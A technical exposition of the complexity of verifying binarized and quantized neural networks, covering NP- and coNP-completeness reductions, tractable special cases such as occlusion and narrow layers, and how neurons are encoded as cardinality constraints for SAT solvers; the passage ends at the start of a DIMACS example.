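Goyal and Dutta describe the constants 2 and m - 1 as the values of extra neurons, but a BNN neuron can't have the value 2, so these are integer biases. This matters little for trained networks, where batch normalization already shifts the thresholds. Under the stricter definition of Cheng and colleagues, with a bias weight of +1 or -1, the construction needs a small change. A bias of +1 is enough for "or", as in the tidier version above. For "and", sign(a + b - 1) combines two values, and a tree of such neurons can combine any number. For 400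 clauses, the tree has 399 neurons in nine layers, so the network is still small.

Together, the reductions show that the question remains hard when only the network or only the property is simple. A single layer of neurons is hard to verify if the property combines their outputs, and even the simplest property is hard to verify if the network combines them instead. The question is easy with one neuron and one required output, because the neuron's sum is largest when every input equals its weight, and it is enough to check whether that sum reaches zero.

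Both reductions let the input vary freely, while most users ask about robustness around a given image. Goyal and Dutta extend their proof to non-uniform occlusion, in which the covered pixels can take different values. They represent each variable in the formula with one pixel. The first layer turns a pixel into +1 if its brightness is at least 127.5 (on a scale from 0 to 255) and into -1 otherwise, and the rest of the network evaluates the formula. The reference image can be any image that violates at least one clause, so the network outputs -1 for it. Finding an occlusion that changes this output is then equivalent to finding a satisfying assignment.

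The rectangle in the construction covers the entire image, which is not what people usually mean by occlusion. But the proof still holds if the image is surrounded by pixels that have no connection to the network, and adding enough of them makes the rectangle an arbitrarily small fraction of the picture.

### Why a no is harder to prove than a yes

For a question in NP, every *yes* has a witness that a computer can check quickly, but a *no* may not. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every *no* has such a witness. "Is this network safe?" is in coNP because a risky input shows that the answer is no. It is also coNP-complete by the same reductions, because the network of Goyal and Dutta never outputs +1 if and only if its formula is unsatisfiable. Sälzer and Lange draw the corresponding conclusion for ReLU networks and properties that must hold for all inputs.

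Suppose every safe BNN had a proof of its safety whose length was polynomial in the size of the question and which a computer could check quickly. Then every unsatisfiable 3SAT formula would also have such a proof of its unsatisfiability, namely the proof that the network built from the formula never outputs +1. Since unsatisfiability is coNP-complete, every problem in coNP would then belong to NP, and the two classes would be equal.

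Most complexity theorists expect that NP ≠ coNP, which is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. If P were equal to NP, every problem in NP could be decided by a fast method, and reversing the answers of these methods would decide every problem in coNP, so NP and coNP would be equal.

A particular no answer can still have a short proof. For the small network, the formula y = -x1·x2·x3 proves a no in one line. For two digit classes that must both reach a score of 90, counting the places where their output weights differ can be enough. But if NP ≠ coNP, no proof format gives short proofs for all safe networks, so anyone who asks a solver to document its no answers has to expect some enormous proofs.

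Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, *Transformation*, also called P versus NP an open question on 3 December 2026. The column reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI had published computer-checked proofs in late November that VP and VNP differ. VP and VNP are algebraic counterparts of P and NP, in which variables can take values such as fractions instead of only 0 and 1. Many experts saw proving this difference as a step that had to come before resolving P versus NP, but it is unknown whether the result helps with the original question.

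A proof that P ≠ NP would confirm that no exact method runs in polynomial time on every BNN, which people who build verifiers already assume. A proof that P = NP would mean that a polynomial-time exact method exists, but as Fortnow points out on the blog Computational Complexity, the algorithm could still be too slow to ever use.

### How the class changes with the question

NP-completeness belongs to a particular combination of network and property. Changing either can change the class.

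| Network | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| BNN | Does some input satisfy a property that is quick to evaluate? | NP-complete |
| BNN | Does no input satisfy it? | coNP-complete |
| ReLU network | Does some input satisfy linear conditions on input and output? | NP-complete |
| Quantized network, fixed number of bits | The same, with linear or bit-vector conditions | NP-complete |
| Quantized network, number of bits given as part of the question | The same, with bit-vector conditions | PSPACE-hard |
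| BNN with some weights or biases left open | Do values exist for them that make the network safe? | no harder than 2QBF |

Verification is also NP-complete for ReLU networks, but the proof is simpler for BNNs. A ReLU network accepts any real number, so a reduction from 3SAT has to force each input to be 0 or 1. The original proof, by Katz and others, used a small group of neurons meant to detect values near 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange show that values in between, such as 0.5, also pass the test. Their replacement computes the distance between x and 1/2 and subtracts 1/2, which gives zero only for x = 0 and x = 1. A BNN with binary inputs doesn't need this step. Sälzer and Lange also show that ReLU verification stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and one output, much as one layer is enough for BNNs.

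A quantized network computes with numbers of a few bits each, often 8, and a BNN is the one-bit case. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021) proves that verifying quantized networks with bit-vector specifications is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains both NP and coNP, and most theorists believe it is larger than either.

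The specification language's bitwise logic is responsible for this. A bit-vector specification can apply "and", "or" and "not" to all the bits of a number at once. These operations become powerful because the question includes the width of each number in bits, written in binary. A width of 1,048,576 takes only 21 binary digits to write, but a single input neuron of that width holds over a million bits.

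The proof uses such long numbers as truth tables. It starts from formulas that mix "for every" with "there exists", such as "for every u there exists an e that differs from u". Deciding whether such formulas are true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. Since u can be 0 or 1, two-bit numbers are enough for this example. The network outputs the constant 01 for u, which lists both cases, and the solver chooses two bits for e, one for each case. The property requires e and u to differ in every position, so e = 10 satisfies it, with e being 1 when u is 0 and 0 when u is 1. With k "for every" variables, the numbers have 2^k bits, and one bitwise formula checks all 2^k cases together.

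Researchers have disagreed about the source of the extra hardness. Henzinger and colleagues attribute it to the networks, because satisfying a bit-vector formula without a network is only NP-complete. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) speak of a widespread misunderstanding and attribute the hardness to the richer specification language, not to quantization. But the language is not enough on its own either, because they also prove that verification with bit-vector specifications is still NP-complete when the precision is fixed so that each number takes up as much room in the question as in the network.

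Reaching PSPACE-hardness therefore requires both bitwise operations on whole numbers and numbers exponentially longer than their description. The usual argument for membership in NP then fails because the witness is an input, and writing one out can take exponential space. Just twenty "for every" variables require million-bit arithmetic, which no deployed network uses. Henzinger and colleagues themselves remark that the logic is stronger than common specifications require.

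Later papers often omit the condition about bit-vector specifications. For example, *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) says in its introduction that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, but does not mention the condition. This could easily mislead readers about BNNs, which are one-bit quantized networks. Verifying BNNs is not PSPACE-hard unless NP equals PSPACE, because a witness has a fixed number of bits per input and can be checked by running the network once. The complexity class can also depend on the type of network. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025), for example, concerns networks that take graphs as inputs.

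One can also leave some of a network's weights or biases open and ask whether there are values that make it safe, meaning that for every input, the risk property does not hold. Cheng and colleagues reduce this question to 2QBF, the satisfiability problem for formulas with one "there exists" followed by one "for all".

In its original form, without offsets, the small network outputs +1 on (-1, -1, -1), which breaks the rule that y must not be +1 when x1 and x2 are both -1. Now suppose the bias b of the output neuron can be chosen, so that y = sign(h1 + h2 + h3 + b). The rule covers two inputs, for which the hidden values add up to +1 and -3. Choosing b = -2 makes both totals negative, so the network satisfies the rule. But it now outputs +1 on only one of the eight inputs, (+1, +1, -1), instead of four. A large enough negative bias would satisfy the rule by making the output always -1, so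 the question needs a condition on accuracy to exclude such useless answers. This is why Cheng and colleagues speak of choosing biases "without sacrificing performance".

Checking proposed weights means verifying the resulting network on all inputs, which is coNP-complete in general, so the weights are not a witness in the sense of NP. The reduction to 2QBF shows that choosing weights is no harder than 2QBF, but showing that it is equally hard would take a reduction in the other direction.

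### What NP-hardness predicts about a trained network

Unless P = NP, no exact verifier runs in polynomial time on every BNN. The reductions also limit how much a better algorithm could help. One of them uses exactly one network input per 3SAT variable, so a verifier that took about 1.1^n steps for n inputs would solve 3SAT with n variables in roughly the same time.

NP-hardness describes how the worst-case running time grows over an infinite family of networks, so it can't be used to predict how long it will take to verify one property of one trained network. The networks in the proofs also differ from trained ones. Their neurons have four or five connections each, copied from a formula that someone may have chosen because it is difficult. A neuron in a network trained on images may have hundreds of connections, with weights that depend on the data. The proofs give no reason to think that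 training either produces or avoids the difficult cases.

A problem's complexity class also doesn't rule out large practical gains from better engineering. Henzinger and colleagues tested the robustness of a 6-bit network on handwritten digits, letting each pixel change by up to two brightness levels. The best earlier setup solved 20 of 99 cases in the allotted time, and their improved encoding solved 94. When pixels could change by up to four levels, the earlier setup solved one case and theirs solved 54, a little over half of the total.

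The time a solver needs to answer a question can depend more on the property than on the size of the network. On the digit network of Cheng and colleagues, with their faster encoding, the solver needed 57 seconds for a threshold of 30, almost 11 minutes for 60 and one minute for 90. On a traffic-sign network with 500 neurons per hidden layer, it ran out of time after 90 minutes at a threshold of 300. It answered each of four questions about a network with twice as many neurons per layer in less than ten minutes, though all four used lower thresholds relative to the network's size.

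Cheng and colleagues suspect that the difficult thresholds lie close to the point where the answer switches from yes to no. They did not test this, but it is plausible because there are many witnesses far below that point, and far above it the solver may reach a contradiction early. If a question times out, a user can therefore try other thresholds. A yes at a higher threshold implies a yes at the original one, and a no at a lower threshold implies a no. For the traffic-sign network, the solver found a yes at 200 and a no at 475, so the answer at 300 is still unknown.

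## Restrictions that make the question easier

Verification is NP-hard for BNNs and properties in general, but narrower questions may still have fast methods. The usual approach is to limit some quantity k, such as the number of inputs that can change. How much this helps depends on where k appears in the running time. A method that takes n^k steps on n inputs is polynomial for any fixed k, but with hundreds of inputs it becomes impractical at around k = 5. Problems with a method of this type belong to the class XP. A method that takes 2^k · n steps stays usable for larger k, because the power of n is the same for every k. Problems with a method of this second type are called fixed-parameter tractable (FPT).

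### A single neuron

Whether one neuron can output +1 depends only on its largest possible sum, and local robustness is just as easy to check. Flipping one input lowers the sum by at most 2, which happens when the input agrees with its weight. Suppose a neuron with 784 inputs has a sum of 40 on the reference input. After 20 such flips the sum is 0 and the output is still +1, but one more changes the output to -1. The neuron is therefore robust up to a Hamming distance of 20. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, prove that a similar rule, flipping the inputs that contribute most to the current answer, works for arbitrary weights.

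The rule for a single neuron is also useful inside larger networks. If at most 20 inputs can flip, a first-layer neuron with a sum of 40 has a constant output, and a solver can drop it from the question. Kim and Luedtke extend this to later layers by using what they know about one layer's possible outputs to find neurons in the next layer that can take only one value. In the small network with the reference (+1, +1, +1) and one flip, h1 has a sum of 3 and cannot change, so the output depends only on h2 and h3.

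### A few flipped inputs

If at most r inputs can differ from the reference, a program can simply try every combination. For an image of 784 black-or-white pixels, the number of cases grows as follows:

| r | Images within Hamming distance r | Time at a million runs per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 785 | under a millisecond |
| 2 | 307,721 | 0.3 seconds |
| 3 | about 80 million | 80 seconds |
| 5 | about 2.45 trillion | 28 days |
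| 10 | about 2.3 × 10^22 | about 730 million years |

This is enough to check whether a classifier can tolerate one or two stuck pixels or wrong bits, but not whether it can withstand deliberate attacks, since an attacker can change ten pixels of a handwritten digit and leave it readable.

A cleverer method could skip many cases, but its running time would probably still have r in the exponent. Suppose a county wants to build at most r fire stations so that every town either has a station or neighbours a town that has one. A BNN can represent this problem with one input per town, where +1 means that the town gets a station. One hidden neuron per town computes the "or" of that town's input and its neighbours' inputs, and the output neuron computes the "and" of all the hidden neurons. With no stations, every input is -1 and so is the output. The output can change within Hamming distance r of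 this input exactly when r stations are enough.

This is the dominating set problem, which most complexity theorists believe is not FPT. Checking local robustness with r as the parameter is at least as hard. Barceló and colleagues prove a related result for ReLU networks, where the problem moves up a hierarchy of presumably harder classes as the number of layers grows.

### Few neurons in the first layer

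Everything after the first layer depends only on that layer's outputs. If the first layer has k neurons, it has at most 2^k output patterns, and a program can run the rest of the network on each. The program must also determine which patterns the inputs can produce.

With k = 2 neurons and 784 inputs, each input has a column of two weights, one for each neuron. There are four possible columns: (+1, +1), (+1, -1), (-1, +1) and (-1, -1). Swapping the values of two inputs with the same column leaves both neurons' sums unchanged, so the output depends only on how many inputs with each column are +1. If each column is shared by 196 inputs, each count lies between 0 and 196, which gives 197^4 cases, or about 1.5 billion. Trying every combination of input values would take 2^784 runs, a number with 237 digits.

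Inputs with opposite columns can also share a group, because setting an input with column (-1, -1) to +1 has the same effect as setting one with column (+1, +1) to -1. That leaves two groups of 392 inputs, so there are only 393^2 = 154,449 cases.

The argument assumes that the property concerns only the outputs. A precondition such as "pixel 5 is white" would distinguish between inputs in the same group. The argument still works for local robustness if the inputs are grouped differently. A flip raises or lowers each of the two sums by 2, so it has one of four possible effects, and only the number of flips with each effect matters. Up to five flips can be divided among the four effects in 126 ways, which replace the 2.45 trillion images in the table.

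The number of possible columns doubles with each additional neuron. With 20 neurons there are more than a million, so 784 randomly chosen columns would probably all be different. Each group would then contain a single input, and there would again be 2^784 cases. In theory the problem is still FPT in k, because for each pattern the group counts are the unknowns of an integer program with at most 2^k variables, and Lenstra proved in 1983 that integer programs with a fixed number of variables can be solved in polynomial time. But the constant factor is so large that this is of little practical use.

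Reading the inputs one at a time and recording which combinations of running counts are possible so far is usually better. With k neurons and 784 inputs, there are at most 785^k combinations at each step, or about 484 million for k = 3 and 10^29 for k = 10. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) builds on this idea to calculate SHAP values, which divide the credit for a network's answer among its inputs. Each counter stops at R, the number of agreements the neuron needs, because further agreements make no difference. For a network of width W, the construction takes about R^W times a polynomial number of steps. It turns the network into a chain of small tables. A program can also search these tables for an input with a given output, so the result applies to verification too.

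According to Marzouk and colleagues, calculating SHAP values for BNNs is in XP if only the width W is limited and FPT if both W and R are. Limiting the depth does not help, because the problem is already hard with one hidden layer. With W = 10 and R = 5, the counters have at most 6^10 combinations, or about 60 million. But a neuron with 784 connections that needs only five agreements outputs +1 on almost every input, so a small R is mainly useful when neurons have few connections. The width is a bigger obstacle, because even the hidden layers of the brain-implant network have 256 neurons, and 2^256 patterns are too many.

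Narrow layers make BNNs easier to verify because each neuron outputs only one bit. By contrast, *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete even at width 4 with a single real-valued input. The proof encodes a truth assignment in the base-4 digits of that input, with 1 for true and 3 for false, and the layers decode the digits one after another.

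Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study a ReLU network of width 4 applied repeatedly to its own output. Whether the output ever reaches a given region is undecidable if the number of repetitions is unlimited. A BNN that maps four bits to four bits, however, has only 16 states, so it must repeat a state within 16 steps.

### One colour over a rectangle

Uniform occlusion, which covers a rectangle of the image with a single colour c, is the restriction closest to a realistic disturbance. Goyal and Dutta prove that checking robustness against it takes polynomial time, even if c can be any real number.

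When the rectangle's position is fixed, each covered pixel has the value c and the others keep their values. Every first-layer sum then has the form m·c + q, where m is the sum of the neuron's weights on the covered pixels and q comes from the remaining pixels and the bias. As c increases, this sum crosses zero at most once, at c = -q/m, so each first-layer neuron changes its output at most once. Between these breakpoints, the outputs of the first layer and all later layers are constant. With N first-layer neurons, there are at most N breakpoints, however many layers follow.

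The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the network on the original image and record the class.
2. For each position of the rectangle, calculate and sort the breakpoints.
3. Choose test colours that cover every possible pattern of the first layer, and run the network on each.
4. If any run gives a different class, the network is not robust. If none does, it is.

The paper's example has an image with six pixels and a rectangle of colour c that covers four of them. The two first-layer sums are 2c + 3 and 2c + 2, which change sign at c = -1.5 and c = -1. With the printed weights, the network assigns class 3 to the original image and to any image where c is below -1.5 or at least -1, but it assigns class 1 in between. (The printed table of intermediate values contains some arithmetic errors.) Testing only a few colours could easily miss this interval, which is half a unit wide. But if brightness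 runs from 0 to 255, the interval contains no valid colours, and the network is robust. Tests on real images therefore have to use colours within the valid range.

The printed choice of test colours is also wrong. Goyal and Dutta test every breakpoint and one value 0.1 below the smallest. This works if all the sums increase with c, as in their example, because each neuron then switches to +1 at its breakpoint and stays there. But a neuron with the sum -c + 1 is +1 at its breakpoint c = 1 and becomes -1 only beyond it. If this neuron determines the output, the algorithm tests c = 1 and c = 0.9, gets +1 both times and reports that the network is robust, even though the output is -1 at c = 2. The pseudocode at the end has the same error.

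The algorithm can be repaired by adding a colour between each pair of neighbouring breakpoints and one above the largest. The breakpoints themselves must stay in the set because, for example, two neurons with the sums c - 1 and -c + 1 are both +1 only at c = 1. The repaired set has at most 2N + 1 colours, so the method is still polynomial.

The printed running time also needs correcting. It takes the number of multiplications in one run to be the product of all the layer widths, which would make the bound exponential in the depth. The actual number is the sum of the products of neighbouring widths. For 784 inputs and ten hidden layers of 256 neurons, that sum is about 790,000 up to the last hidden layer, while the product of all the widths is about 10^27.

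A 5-by-5 rectangle can occupy 576 positions in a 28-by-28 image. With 256 first-layer neurons, the repaired method needs at most 513 runs per position, or 295,488 in total. If the image has only 256 brightness levels, trying every level takes 147,456 runs, so the breakpoints are unnecessary. Breakpoints save time when the first layer is small or the brightness scale is fine.

The same reasoning applies to any change that depends on one number and enters the first-layer sums linearly, such as fading one image into another. It doesn't apply to ReLU networks, because their later layers can create new breakpoints. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that verifying these networks is NP-hard even with one input and one output.

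With d independent colours, each first-layer neuron of a BNN changes its output along a flat boundary in d-dimensional space. N such boundaries divide the space into at most about N^d regions, so the question can still be answered in polynomial time for a fixed d. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives evidence that no method for ReLU networks, even those with two layers, can keep the number of inputs out of the exponent of the running time.

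Non-uniform occlusion remains NP-complete because every covered pixel has its own value, so the number of unknowns grows with the rectangle's area. Small rectangles are still manageable if the pixels are black or white. A 3-by-3 rectangle has 512 possible patterns and 676 positions in a 28-by-28 image, which makes 346,112 cases. A 10-by-10 rectangle has 2^100 patterns at every position.

Uniform occlusion is a reasonable model of a plain sticker or a dead block of sensor pixels. A yes answer means that such a disturbance can cause a real failure, but a no answer does not rule out failures caused by a patterned sticker or one partly in shadow.

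### Tree-like wiring and decision diagrams

The question is also easy if every input and every hidden neuron feeds into only one neuron, so that the network forms a tree. A verifier can then work forward from the inputs, finding which outputs each neuron can produce. Each value arriving at a neuron depends on a separate set of inputs, so any combination of individually possible values can occur. This neuron-by-neuron method is therefore exact on a tree, although it failed on the small network, where h1 and h2 share their inputs.

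The method can also find the smallest number of flips that changes the output, by choosing the changes at each neuron that require the fewest flips. Take a tree of 729 inputs in which every neuron has three incoming connections with weight +1. If all inputs are +1, changing a neuron's output requires changing two of its three incoming values. The tree has six layers, so it takes 2^6 = 64 flips to change the final output.

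Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, and pathwidth measures how far it is from being a path. *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters* (2018) describes how to convert logical circuits with small treewidth or pathwidth into forms that are easy to analyse. A circuit of pathwidth k becomes an ordered binary decision diagram, a flow chart that reads the inputs in a fixed order and ends in true or false. The diagram's width is at most 2^((k+2)·2^(k+2)), which is about 17 million for k = 1 and 2^64 for k = 2.

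Ordinary BNNs are far from these cases. Two fully connected layers of 256 neurons have a treewidth of 256, even before the neurons are expanded into counting circuits. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026) also uses treewidth to find easy cases, but for training networks rather than verifying them.

A decision diagram for a single neuron stays small. For a neuron with 784 inputs, weights of +1 or -1 and no bias, the diagram only has to count agreements and disagreements between inputs and weights, which takes 154,056 nodes. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) bounds the diagram's size for any integer weights by the number of inputs times the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. Given a diagram for the whole network, finding the smallest number of input flips that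 changes the answer takes time linear in the diagram's size. Building that diagram is difficult because combining two diagrams can multiply their sizes, and there is no polynomial bound for a whole network.

The diagrams can still be small in practice. Shi and colleagues trained networks to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. The networks had binary neuron outputs but real-valued weights, and each neuron in the first two layers received only a small patch of the layer's input. For a network that distinguished 0 from 1, the team built an exact representation with 5,900 nodes, using a more compact relative of decision diagrams.

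This let them answer questions about far more inputs than a small neighbourhood contains. For one image of a 0, they found that the network output 0 as long as three particular pixels stayed white, whatever the other 253 pixels were. This held even when the researchers filled in the other pixels to look like a 1.

Two networks that distinguish 1 from 2, with the same architecture but different random starting weights, had similar accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%. But changing the answer on a test image took an average of 4.47 flipped pixels for the first network and only 2.61 for the second. These averages are based on exact distances. A solver would normally need several yes-or-no questions to find the distance for each image. The method depends on the diagram fitting into memory, and nobody can tell from a network's size alone whether it will.

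## Translating the network and the property into constraints

A trained network is a file of weights and decimal numbers. SAT solvers take clauses as input and integer programming solvers take linear inequalities, so verification needs a program, called the encoder, to convert the network into one of these forms. For the method to be exact, every risky input must correspond to a solution of the constraints, and every solution must correspond to a risky input.

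### One whole-number threshold per neuron

Most neurons in trained BNNs do more than add up products and take the sign. They add a bias, and batch normalization then rescales the result with constants learned in training. Writing s for the sum of inputs times weights, the steps are:

1. Add the bias: t = s + b.
2. Rescale: z = α(t - μ)/σ + γ.
3. Output +1 if z is zero or more, and -1 otherwise.

After training, all five constants are fixed numbers, and σ is positive. If the scale α is positive too, the condition z ≥ 0 rearranges to

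s ≥ μ - b - σγ/α.

The right-hand side is a single decimal number. Since s is always a whole number, the encoder can round the right-hand side up to the next integer without changing the neuron's output on any input.

Narodytska and colleagues work through an example of a neuron with the sum x1 - x2 and the constants b = -0.5, α = 0.12, μ = -0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. The threshold is -0.1 + 0.5 - 2·0.1/0.12, or about -1.27, which rounds up to -1. The sum can only be -2, 0 or 2, so it falls below the threshold only when x1 is -1 and x2 is +1. The neuron can therefore be encoded without decimals, because it outputs +1 exactly when the clause "x1 or not-x2" is true.

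If the scale α is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality. The condition becomes s ≤ μ - b - σγ/α, and the encoder has to round the threshold down. Narodytska and colleagues round down, but their printed rule keeps the "≥". In their own example, α = -0.12 and the threshold is about 2.07, which rounds down to 2. The correct condition, x1 - x2 ≤ 2, always holds, so the neuron is constant. The printed rule gives x1 - x2 ≥ 2, which holds on one input out of four. Jia and Rinard reverse both the comparison and the rounding. Kovásznai, Kiss and Mlinkó (2023) do the same in *Formal verification for quantized neural networks* and also print the code. If α is zero, the output depends only on the sign of γ, so the neuron is constant.

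### The neuron as a count

The threshold, C, still applies to a sum of +1s and -1s. As before, m agreements among n inputs give a sum of 2m - n, where n excludes missing connections. The sum reaches C when m is at least (n + C)/2, and rounding this up gives D, the minimum number of agreements needed. In the example above, n = 2 and C = -1 give 0.5, so D is 1 and at least one of "x1" and "not-x2" must be true. For the neurons of the small network, n = 3 and C = 0 give 1.5, so D is 2.

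A condition of the form "at least D of these n literals are true" is a cardinality constraint. Imposing it alone would force the neuron to output +1, so the encoder ties it to a variable v for the neuron's output, which is true exactly when at least D literals are true. This is called a reified cardinality constraint. It requires that if v is true, at least D literals are true, and that if v is false, at most D - 1 are. Both rules are necessary. Without the second, a solver could set v to false even when all n literals are true, and report witnesses on which the real network behaves differently.

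An "at most" condition, such as the one a negative scale produces, can be rewritten as an "at least" condition, because at most k of n literals are true exactly when at least n - k of their negations are. Some preconditions also have the "at most" form. For a fixed reference image, "pixel i differs from the reference" is a literal, so a limit on the Hamming distance is a cardinality constraint.

A convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter at many positions, needs one constraint per filter and position. Jia and Rinard's smaller convolutional network applies 16 filters of 4 by 4 pixels at 14 by 14 positions of a digit image. Its first layer therefore has 3,136 neurons, but each has at most 16 inputs.

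### Greyscale pixels

A pixel with more than two brightness levels needs more than one Boolean variable. Writing the level in binary would take few variables, but the digits have different place values (1, 2, 4 and so on), so the first-layer sums would no longer be simple counts.

Jia and Rinard use a thermometer code instead. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 in the reference image and can change by up to 2. The encoder creates four variables, t1 to t4, and sets the brightness to 98 plus the number of them that are true. Each true variable adds 1, so a first-layer neuron counts four literals for this pixel, and the encoder moves the constant 98 into the neuron's threshold. Extra clauses of the form "t1 or not-t2" ensure that the true variables come first. Otherwise brightness 100 would have six different codes, and the solver might examine each one separately. The encoder needs no separate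 constraint for the limits of the brightness scale. A reference pixel of 254 can only rise to 255, so it gets three variables instead of four.

Coarser inputs need fewer variables. For handwritten digits, with brightness between 0 and 1, Jia and Rinard round every pixel to a multiple of 0.61. They consider changes of at most 0.3 in either direction, so a pixel's possible values span at most 0.6 and include at most one point where the rounding switches from one multiple to the next. Each pixel therefore needs at most one variable. The rounding is part of the network they train and verify, so the result is still exact for that network. Narodytska and colleagues go further and first convert each pixel to black or white, which reduces accuracy by less than one percent.

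Kovásznai and colleagues apply the same idea to neurons with more than two output levels. A neuron with five levels gets four output variables, one for each point where its output switches. Each variable has its own cardinality constraint, and the four constraints use the same literals with different thresholds.

### The class with the highest score

The output layer usually has no sign function, so the encoder has to compare class scores. Subtracting one score from another cancels the terms where the two classes have the same weight and doubles the terms where they differ, so the comparison also reduces to a count.

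In the two-class version of the small network, class A leads class B by 2(h2 + h3). Class A scores at least as high as B if at least one of h2 and h3 is true, and strictly higher if both are. The threshold for A to win is therefore 1 if ties go to A and 2 if they go to B. Biases in the output layer also shift the threshold.

With ten digit classes, a robustness question needs only nine comparisons, one between the correct class and each other class, plus a clause requiring at least one other class to score higher than the correct one. Ranking all ten classes would require comparing every pair.

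This works only if all classes use the same scale. If batch normalization multiplied each score by its own constant, the difference would contain unequal decimal coefficients and would no longer be a count. Jia and Rinard therefore use one scale for the whole output layer. On CIFAR-10, one of their networks reached 55.22% accuracy with the shared scale, 54.74% with separate scales, and 52.04% with no normalization in the last layer.

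### Writing a count as clauses

CNF has no operator for "at least D", so the encoder must express it in clauses, most directly by listing combinations. For example, at least two of a, b and c are true if every pair contains a true one, which takes three clauses. For a neuron with 784 inputs and a threshold of 392, this method takes about 6 × 10^234 clauses.

All practical encodings add auxiliary variables that hold intermediate results. Narodytska and colleagues use the sequential counter from Sinz, in *Towards an Optimal CNF Encoding of Boolean Cardinality Constraints*. It reads the literals one at a time and keeps a row of variables that say whether at least one, at least two and so on have been true so far. With four literals and a threshold of 3, it might run like this:

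| Literal | Value | At least 1 so far | At least 2 so far | At least 3 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | true | true | false | false |
| Second | false | true | false | false |
| Third | true | true | true | false |
| Fourth | true | true | true | true |

The bottom right entry is the neuron's output. Each entry follows from the row above and the current literal. For example, "at least 2 so far" is true if it was already true, or if the current literal is true and "at least 1" was already true. Each such rule takes four clauses.

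The counter has one variable for each combination of literal and count, so n inputs and a threshold of D require n·D variables. With 784 inputs and a threshold of 392, a single neuron needs 307,328 variables and about 1.2 million clauses. About half of these variables are unnecessary, because the count cannot exceed the number of literals read and because low counts near the end can no longer reach the threshold. Omitting them leaves 154,056 variables, the same as the number of nodes in the decision diagram for such a neuron. If the threshold is above half the inputs, the encoding can count disagreements instead. At a threshold of 700, it only has to check whether there are at least 85 disagreements.

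Small filters greatly reduce the number of variables. Each of the 3,136 convolutional neurons mentioned above needs 16 × 8 = 128 variables if its inputs are binary and its threshold is 8. The whole layer then needs about 400,000 variables, not much more than a single neuron connected to all 784 pixels.

Sinz also describes a counter that adds up the literals as binary numbers, the way a processor does. It needs only about 2n variables, but it makes unit propagation less effective. Unit propagation is the step that takes a SAT solver the least computation: when all literals but one in a clause are false, the solver sets the last one to true. Once a list that allows at most k true literals has k of them, unit propagation with the sequential counter sets all the others to false. With the binary counter it may not, so the solver has to find their values by trial and error.

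In *Cardinality Networks and their Applications*, Asín, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues divide the literals into blocks and sort each block with a fixed pattern of two-way comparisons, so that the true values come first. They then merge the blocks, keeping only as many places as the threshold requires. The output is true if place D of the sorted list is true. This encoding, called a cardinality network, propagates as well as the sequential counter, and its size grows as n·(log D)² instead of n·D.

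The table compares the forms for one neuron with 784 inputs and a threshold of 392. Each form makes the neuron's output true if and only if the threshold is met. The sizes follow from the published constructions, without further simplification.

| Form | Auxiliary variables | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Listing all combinations | none | about 6 × 10^234 clauses |
| Sequential counter | about 307,000 | about 1.2 million clauses |
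| Cardinality network | about 45,000 | about 134,000 clauses |
| Binary counter | about 1,600 | about 11,000 clauses |
| Pseudo-Boolean or linear inequalities | none | 2 inequalities |

Papers on BNNs give different sizes for the CNF encoding because they refer to different rows of this table. Jia and Rinard give n·D for sequential counters and n·(log D)² for cardinality networks, both up to a constant factor. Yang and colleagues state that the CNF's variables and clauses per neuron grow in proportion to n. They don't name an encoding, but this fits the binary counter and not the sequential one.

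In practice, a formula's size also depends on the question. The formulas of Narodytska and colleagues averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, and the largest had about 3 million variables and 12 million clauses. Their network had hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons. With thresholds at half the number of inputs, full counters for the first layer alone would take about 61 million variables. The formulas were probably so much smaller because most pixels could not switch between black and white within the allowed change, which makes them constants that the encoder can drop from every count.

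A smaller formula is not necessarily faster to solve. Wynn (2018), in *A comparison of encodings for cardinality constraints in a SAT solver*, tested the sequential counter against a tree-based and a sorting-based encoding on a range of combinatorial problems, and the sequential counter was the fastest. For BNNs the evidence is mixed. Jia and Rinard ran the same solver with two encodings on 40 digit images. On a small convolutional network, the solver took an average of 0.060 seconds with sequential counters and 0.034 with cardinality networks. On a larger one, sequential counters were faster, at 0.242 seconds against 0.388. They had trained the larger network to have very low thresholds, and the size of a sequential counter, which grows with n·D, stays manageable when D is 3.

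### The small network in 28 clauses

With three inputs per neuron, listing all combinations is the shortest encoding. A neuron h that needs two of a, b and c takes six clauses. Three of them make h true when two conditions hold:

- not-a or not-b or h
- not-a or not-c or h
- not-b or not-c or h

The other three make h false when two conditions fail:

- a or b or not-h
- a or c or not-h
- b or c or not-h

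The question is whether y can be +1 when x1 is +1 and x2 equals x3. This question adds four clauses: "x1", "y", "x2 or not-x3" and "not-x2 or x3". The last two together require x2 and x3 to be equal.

SAT solvers read such formulas in DIMACS, a plain text format. Variables are numbers, a minus sign means "not", and a 0 ends each clause. Below, 1 to 3 stand for x1 to x3, 4 to 6 for h1 to h3, and 7 for y. The first line gives the number of variables, 7, and the number of clauses, 28. Each of the next four lines encodes one neuron, and the last line encodes the question.

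```
p cnf 7 28
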